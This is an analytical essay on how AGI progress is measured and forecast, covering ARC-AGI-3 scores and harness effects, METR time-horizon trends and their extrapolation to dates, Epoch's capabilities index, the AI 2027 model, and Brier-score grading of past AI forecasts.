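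Specialised systems show the same weakness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A year earlier, the best verified commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 (ARC Prize, 2025), though the two figures may come from different sets of puzzles. Nobody would expect the small network to write a letter or fix a bug, so a score of about 36% can't by itself be a measure of general intelligence.

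In *Measuring What Matters*, a 2025 systematic review by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half the benchmarks covered concepts with vague or disputed definitions, such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. The ARC Prize Foundation tests commercial models on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, which has only 55 games, so even a gap of several points between two models could be due to chance.

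### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for about five years. The 2024 competition raised the best score from 33% to 55.5%, but *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) still described the benchmark as unbeaten. ARC-AGI-2, which has longer chains of rules, appeared in March 2025, and by November 2026 ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on it. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

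| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The rise on the standard setup must come mostly from the models, because that setup gives each of them the same minimal interface. But the scoring makes the rise look more sudden than it was. Suppose a model has the same chance p of working out each level, plays solved levels as efficiently as people and stops at the first level it can't solve. Its expected score in a five-level game is

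> (p + 2p² + 3p³ + 4p⁴ + 5p⁵)/15

Scores of 0.5%, 7.8% and 62.7% then correspond to values of p of about 7%, 42% and 88%. This is only a rough guide, because the real levels get harder as a game goes on. But it suggests that models were improving substantially while the headline score was still very low, so a low score on a test like this is poor evidence that a high one is far off.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize, which published the report, had wrongly expected models to need many more actions than people even after learning to solve the games. Models now tend either to miss how a game works or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

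The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, but it kept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished. The baseline for each level is the median among those who completed it, so Astra outperformed a group that excluded everyone who got stuck. A typical person would score well below 100%, so "under 1% against 100%" overstated the gap in March.

Efficiency can be measured in money as well as in actions. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Measured in money, Astra was still far less efficient than people.

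### How much the setup matters

The software around a model, called a harness, sets which tools the model can use and what it remembers between requests (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*). In ARC-AGI-3's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies, and The Decoder reports that it loses the rest of its reasoning after every action. An adapted harness keeps that reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long. OpenAI said in July that these two features had tripled GPT-5.6's scores.

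Astra's results show how much the choice of harness matters. On the standard harness, it scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. On the adapted harness, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard one.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats all providers alike and that a future AGI should be able to cope with it. The adapted harness seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the people in ARC Prize's tests could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The case for a common interface is stronger when models are compared with each other. The choice of harness affects their ranking, since Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 on the standard harness but behind it on the adapted one.

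When a harness contains advice about the games, the model's score partly reflects the intelligence of the people who wrote the harness. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another the model scored 0% with and without it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened, but they used the public games, which are easier and which harness designers can study.

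The adapted harness contains no such advice, so it's hard to attribute Astra's 99.9% to human help. Special training is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't inspect what OpenAI trained Astra on. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes narrow preparation less useful, but practice on a wide enough variety of invented games might still prepare a model for them.

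The human contribution to a score is easier to see in competition entries. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system, built on an open model, that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The system kept files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses for each game. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. This engineering is useful, but it means the score reflects the engineers' work as well as the model's ability.

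### Moving goalposts

People who think AGI has arrived complain that sceptics replace every test as soon as a machine passes it. Replacing a saturated test is normal practice, as long as the definition of intelligence isn't changed to avoid conceding a result. The foundation behind the ARC series has kept much the same definition since 2019, although it seems to invite the complaint by calling the gap it measures "a moving target" and planning ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

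Chollet has said that AGI will be here when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4 may depart from that standard. Faisal reports that it will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas. The standard stays the same if ordinary people can do these tasks easily, but if only unusually inventive people can, the foundation will have raised it above human-level intelligence and should say so.

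Companies can also switch to a standard for AGI that they happen to meet. A company does this if its charter defines AGI by paid work but it then announces a new era based on a score on puzzle games.

Sceptics complain that researchers build benchmarks to be solvable, so rising scores may reflect the choice of tasks. A benchmark on which every model scores zero is of little use for comparing models, and most benchmarks need answers that software can grade. ARC-AGI-3 is biased in the opposite direction on difficulty, because its makers looked for games that people could solve and models couldn't, which makes models look less able than they are. But it is still limited to tasks that software can grade. A program can check whether a player has won a game, but no program can reliably check whether a manager handled a dispute well. Drawing tasks at random from real jobs and having people grade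 the results would avoid both biases, at much greater cost.

### Whether AGI is already here

Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that current AI has reached human-level intelligence, judged by the standards we apply to people. General intelligence, they argue, doesn't require perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike mind. Everyone makes mistakes, and no physicist is also an expert in every language and craft. Since current models converse, write, code and solve hard problems across more fields than any one person, they consider it a double standard to deny that these models have general intelligence.

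Marcus, who rejected their argument, co-wrote the psychometric definition with 32 others, so his side now has a published standard. The clearest failure by that standard in 2025 was in retaining new learning, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events, yet he scored above average on IQ tests. Under the psychometric definition, he would have lost most of the points for memory storage and so fallen short of 100%, but few people would say that he lacked general intelligence. Chen and colleagues can fairly claim that the psychometric threshold is stricter than the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence". But Molaison couldn't have held most jobs, and anyone who expects AGI to transform the economy needs the stricter definition.

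Some of the researchers who know the systems best still place AGI in the future. Genewein and colleagues, who include Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, note that AI can already port a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. They still treat human-level AGI as a goal that may be achievable "within the next decade or less".

A test of lasting learning would bear directly on this disagreement. A system could start an unfamiliar job alongside new hires, with the same training and freedom to keep notes, and supervisors could compare their work after one day and after three months. If the system improved as much as the new hires, the strongest remaining objection based on the psychometric scores would be much weaker. If it still made its first-day mistakes in the third month, Chen and colleagues could continue to call it generally intelligent, but it would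 not meet OpenAI's definition.

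## Projecting dates for general intelligence from measured trends

To get from test scores to a date for AGI, forecasters choose a measure of ability, fit a trend to successive models, decide what level counts as AGI, and read off when the trend reaches it. If the measure doubles at a steady pace, the last step is simple arithmetic:

> waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target level / present level)

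A target eight times the present level is three doublings away. People who use this formula mostly disagree about which numbers to put into it.

### METR's time horizon

Many projections start from a measure invented at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how long they take people. The shortest of its 170 tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes 8 hours.

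Professionals averaging about five years' experience made more than 800 timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of any very slow attempt. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

Each model then tried each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a pass or a fail. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success p to the logarithm of the task's length t. Written in terms of odds, the curve is

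> p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^β

The fitting program chooses h and β for each model. When t equals h, the odds are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. A model with that β and a 50% horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 36% of 4-hour tasks and 23% of 8-hour tasks.

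A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's chance of success on two-hour tasks is about even on average, but it varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

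### How fast the horizon has grown

The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a revised suite of 228 tasks, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. These are the doubling times in days:

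| Models included | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 | 196 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 | 131 |
| 2024 onwards | 109 | 89 |

The top row is a weak test of the revision because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, progress looks faster on the revised suite, though METR re-estimated fewer models, and the two sets of models mostly but not completely overlap. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%.

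The choice of years affects the estimated doubling time even more than the choice of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically. After the January revision, *METR Time Horizons* gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which multiplies the horizon by more than ten each year.

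By May 2026 the revised suite was too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

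### A capabilities index

Another way to outlast any single benchmark is to combine many of them. The research group Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 37 benchmarks. The statistical method comes from the theory of school testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, along with a number a for how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The predicted score is

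> 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A program adjusts all these numbers together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. For example, two benchmarks might both have a equal to 1, with a difficulty of 0 for the old one and 4 for the new one. A model that scores 88% on the old one and 12% on the new one has a capability of 2. Another model that has taken only the new test and scores 50% has a capability of 4, and should score 98% on the old one. The index can therefore compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests.

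Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale needs fixed reference points. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch set the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Since early 2024, Epoch's index has risen about twice as fast as before. This supports the faster trend in time horizons, but it isn't independent evidence, because both measures cover models from the same companies, which concentrate on coding and mathematics.

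No score on the index obviously means "as capable as a person", which makes it hard to use for dating AGI. Forecasters therefore tend to convert index scores into time horizons, which adds another source of error. Converting between versions of the index can also change the conclusion. By one reading of Anthropic's own index, Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, represented about six months of progress in two months. When outsiders converted the same data to Epoch's scale, the model was roughly on trend.

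### From a horizon to a date

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. A possible target for the projection is one working month, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues chose partly because new employees start to become useful after about that long. They also cite an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most experts who have a month for a task could found companies and make scientific discoveries.

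The target is 10.4 times the 16-hour estimate, or 3.4 doublings away. At 105 days per doubling, a model would reach it in about 355 days, in March 2027. The wait would be 168 days if the true horizon was 55 hours, and 451 days if it was 8.5 hours. With the original seven-month doubling time, the wait from 16 hours would be about two years.

The choice between the two doubling times moves the date by almost a year, more than the range of uncertainty about the model's horizon does. The same choice had the largest effect on the 2025 projection. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029, but they noted that the pace of 2024 and 2025 would bring it forward to 2027 or late 2026.

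### Errors in the horizon and errors in the trend

METR's suite has few long tasks. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, and people had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee. When a model can do most of the longest tasks, the data contain little information about the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%.

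The estimated horizon depends heavily on the fitted curve, sometimes with odd results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that changing every failure by Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, and a flatter curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Reasonable alternatives to the logistic curve lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

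Task lengths are also uncertain. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its recorded time is too high. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the analysis is consistent with anything from no reduction to 60%.

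These errors have a limited effect on the projected date. If every measured horizon is twice its true length, reaching the target takes one more doubling, which adds 105 days. Even a tenfold error adds less than a year. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

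An error that depends on task length is more serious, because it changes the slope. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. SWE-bench's annotators had underestimated times for the easiest tasks most, which made weaker models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast. ErnestScribbler suspects a similar problem in METR's data but couldn't test for it. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger programmers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

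Equal steps in human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the relationship between the two from data on 228 tasks and 26 models rather than fixing it in advance. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may account for part of the apparent acceleration, but it can't account for all of it. Above that stretch, the best horizon still doubled about every three and a half months, rising from about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year later.

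### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with full instructions, need no knowledge of earlier work and have answers that software can check. Kwa and colleagues scored these tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves of the task set. That is some reason to think the trend extends to real work, although software could grade even the messier tasks.

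Passing an automatic check is also a lower standard than doing the job. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent AI-written code changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

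Real work also requires background knowledge. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on fixes to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. The agents' time horizons therefore reflect how long tasks take a capable newcomer, and would be much shorter if they were based on an experienced insider's times.

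In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares projected horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their models' success at internal research work. He finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons converted from Epoch's index are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies measured tasks by the time their own staff would need, the difference in speed between insiders and newcomers could explain much of this gap.

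If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would delay the projected date by five doublings, or about 17 months at the fast pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, and no single factor can correct the projection. However, four months is a short period for inferring a trend, and the projected figures are well above the range in which METR considers its measurements reliable.

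### AI 2027 and the shape of the curve

The projections so far assume that the doubling time stays fixed. The best-known projection that drops this assumption came with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and two co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a company has a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, meaning a system that does the coding for AI research much faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer.

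The accompanying timelines model estimated this date in two ways. One extended METR's trend to the time horizon such a coder would need. The other estimated when models would master RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and added time for each gap between that benchmark and real work. Both allowed for AI speeding up AI research. In many of the simulations, the time horizon also grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

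A shrinkage of 10% sounds mild, but it has a drastic consequence. If the first doubling takes time T, then all the doublings together take

> T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T

After ten times the length of the first doubling, the horizon is infinite.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. One of the main objections was that this curve guarantees a rapid arrival almost regardless of how capable today's systems are. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches 167 hours in about 28 months from a start of 15 minutes, and in about 36 months from a start of 15 seconds. Under ordinary exponential growth, starting 60 times lower would add almost 27 months instead of 8. Titotal also argued that the model's curves fitted past data poorly, that its developers had given little justification for superexponential growth, and that a chart they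 had circulated didn't show the model's actual output.

Lifland accepted several corrections, including the one about the chart, but defended the curve. He argued that a system that matches people on tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. An exponential never becomes infinite, so if such a system arrives, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when this faster growth would begin or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

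Todd's more concrete reason to expect acceleration is that an AI that has learned to plan and correct itself over weeks may need to learn little more to work for months. A commenter on Todd's essay replied that this isn't true of people, since a junior developer who is good at tasks lasting several weeks can't automatically run a project with a million lines of code.

Past data favour a plain exponential. METR found that it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also becomes infinite at a fixed date. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of about an hour.

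This evidence says little about the future, however, because the curves separate only later. From Mythos Preview's 16 hours, with a first doubling of 105 days, these are the waiting times in days:

| Each doubling takes | To 167 hours | To 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 315 | 546 |
| The same time | 355 | 731 |
| 10% more time than the last | 400 | 989 |

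The dates the curves project for a one-month horizon differ by less than three months, and a single new model could easily be that far off trend. For a one-year horizon, the dates differ by more than a year.

Growth might also slow. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the pace was fast after 2024 because companies rapidly increased their spending on reinforcement learning, and that they can't keep multiplying this spending once it makes up a large share of their computing budgets. It predicted a return to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic instead found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before.

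In December 2025 the *AI 2027* team published a new model that placed full automation of coding about three years later than the original had, mainly because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The model's output still depends heavily on its settings. In spring 2026, Todd reported that Kokotajlo's preferred values put the start of a rapid takeoff about two years away. Thomas Kwa of METR made a simplified version with eight parameters, which put the automation of 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

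### The level that counts as AGI

Even people who agree on the curve can choose different finishing lines. This table extends the Mythos Preview estimate from mid-March 2026 at a constant pace:

| Level to reach | 105-day doubling | 207-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours), 50% success | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours), 50% success | March 2027 | February 2028 |
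| A working month, 80% success | November 2027 | June 2029 |
| A working year (2,000 hours), 50% success | March 2028 | February 2030 |

The third row assumes that the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimated that, at the older pace, 80% success came about 14 months after 50% success. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was closer to 12 times the 80% horizon, which would add a year even at the faster pace. Errors in the task lengths probably account for some of that gap, because they raise the measured 50% horizon for the best models and lower the 80% horizon.

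Many jobs need success rates well above 80%, and horizon estimates at those rates depend almost entirely on the assumed curve. With the logistic curve and a β of 0.86, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes. If the model were instead equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, its 99% horizon would be 14 minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

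None of these levels is AGI under the definitions in the previous section. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, not for an AI that can do any month-long task. The trend does seem to extend beyond one set of software tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a different set of machine-learning problems, although language models had estimated the human times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting points.

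The starting points matter because the date when AI meets a definition of AGI that covers most cognitive work depends on the fields where AI is weakest. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some essential field is 100 times shorter than in software and doubles just as fast, AI will reach any given level there 6.6 doublings later. That delay is nearly two years if horizons double every 105 days, and almost four years if they double every 207 days.

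## Scoring forecasts against what happened

Nobody can check a projected date for AGI until the date arrives, but many narrower forecasts about AI are now old enough to score. Scoring a forecast requires a probability, a closing date, a resolution rule that states what evidence will settle it, and a scoring rule that turns the probability and the outcome into a number. The forecast "There is a 70% chance that a model will score above 90% on SWE-bench Verified by 31 December, according to the public leaderboard" includes everything except the scoring rule, which a tournament's organiser usually supplies.

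### The Brier score

*How to measure the accuracy of forecasts* (Cohen, 2016) starts from the problem that a 30% chance of rain is compatible with both a wet day and a dry one. The usual solution is to score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

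Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same three events:

| Event | Happened? | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes a coding test | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| A laboratory's revenue doubles | No | 60% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.9025 |
| Unemployment reaches 6% | No | 30% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Average | | | 0.18 | | 0.30 |

Both forecasters gave the actual outcome more than a 50% chance on two events and less than 50% on the third. Ben was overconfident, and his mistake on the third event left him with a worse score than he would have got by answering 50% every time.

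Exaggerating doesn't pay on average either. If an event's true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

> (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only if p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The second term measures how uncertain the event was, and no forecaster can reduce it. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

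### Indicators that stand in for AGI

A forecast that gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2035 can't be scored until AGI arrives or 2035 ends, and it will score 0.25 either way. Forecasters therefore look at indicators that can be checked sooner, such as benchmark scores, company revenue and milestones in automating work.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answers both kinds of question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so expected it in 2050. The experts also expected the best 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

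Errors on short-term questions don't show that 2050 is also too late. When the institute compared people's accuracy on short-term questions in an earlier tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, the correlations were all close to zero. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a similar result from a survey of 421 forecasters. Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as those who expected it later.

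People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of *AI 2027*, who expected AGI within several years, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They disagree largely about whether benchmarks are a good proxy for progress towards AGI, so benchmark results can't settle the dispute.

The indicator may also be hard to measure. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra took this as a sign that she had been too conservative. She was probably right, but the estimate's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to distinguish a good forecast from a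 bad one.

### The 2022 tournament

The best-documented tournament began in 2022, when the institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biosecurity to forecast threats to humanity and the trends behind them. The results so far, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, cover 38 of the 172 questions. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened in AI:

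| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Treating the rows as four yes-or-no questions gives the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both scores are far worse than they would get by answering 50% every time.

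General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's members beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

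### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters in the Epoch AI survey and LEAP had already seen what chatbots could do. In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had argued in March 2025 for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that AI researchers came somewhat closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

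The table combines results from Todd and Epoch AI with two predictions from *AI 2027*. Revenue is annualised, meaning the current month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
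| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
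| Revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | *AI 2027* | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | Survey respondents | 2% | 0.6% | Too fast |

Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025, although he was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel. He says that in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20% because each roughly doubles the odds of solving a problem.

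Revenue surprised even people who expected very fast progress. Many survey respondents assumed it would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Todd may have overcorrected when he later predicted $225 billion for the end of 2026, and he thinks this could be too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Mathematics produced the largest misses. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.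 Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, so a question that requires it would stay open until then. The dispute over credit matters less to the panel's question, which also counts substantial assistance by AI.

Brier scores, where lower is better, would be misleading here. If the proof counts, Todd's 7% scores 0.86 and the panel's 60% scores 0.16, but Todd's question was harder because its deadline was 13 years earlier. A 60% chance by 2040 still gets a fairly good score if the event happens in 2026, though most people who gave that answer were probably very surprised. Tournament organizers can reduce this problem by asking for probabilities at several dates.

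### How *AI 2027* graded itself

*AI 2027* describes a single path with dates and numbers but doesn't give them probabilities, so it can't be graded with a Brier score. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, instead estimated how fast each quantity was moving compared with the predicted pace. In February 2026, its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put overall progress at about 65% of that pace.

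That number depends on how one averages. The team averaged by category. Taking the 15 predictions individually instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team rejected this method because seven of them concerned computing power, which it considers less informative about AI's abilities. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the model's central path, or 66% when compared with the team's faulty published graph.

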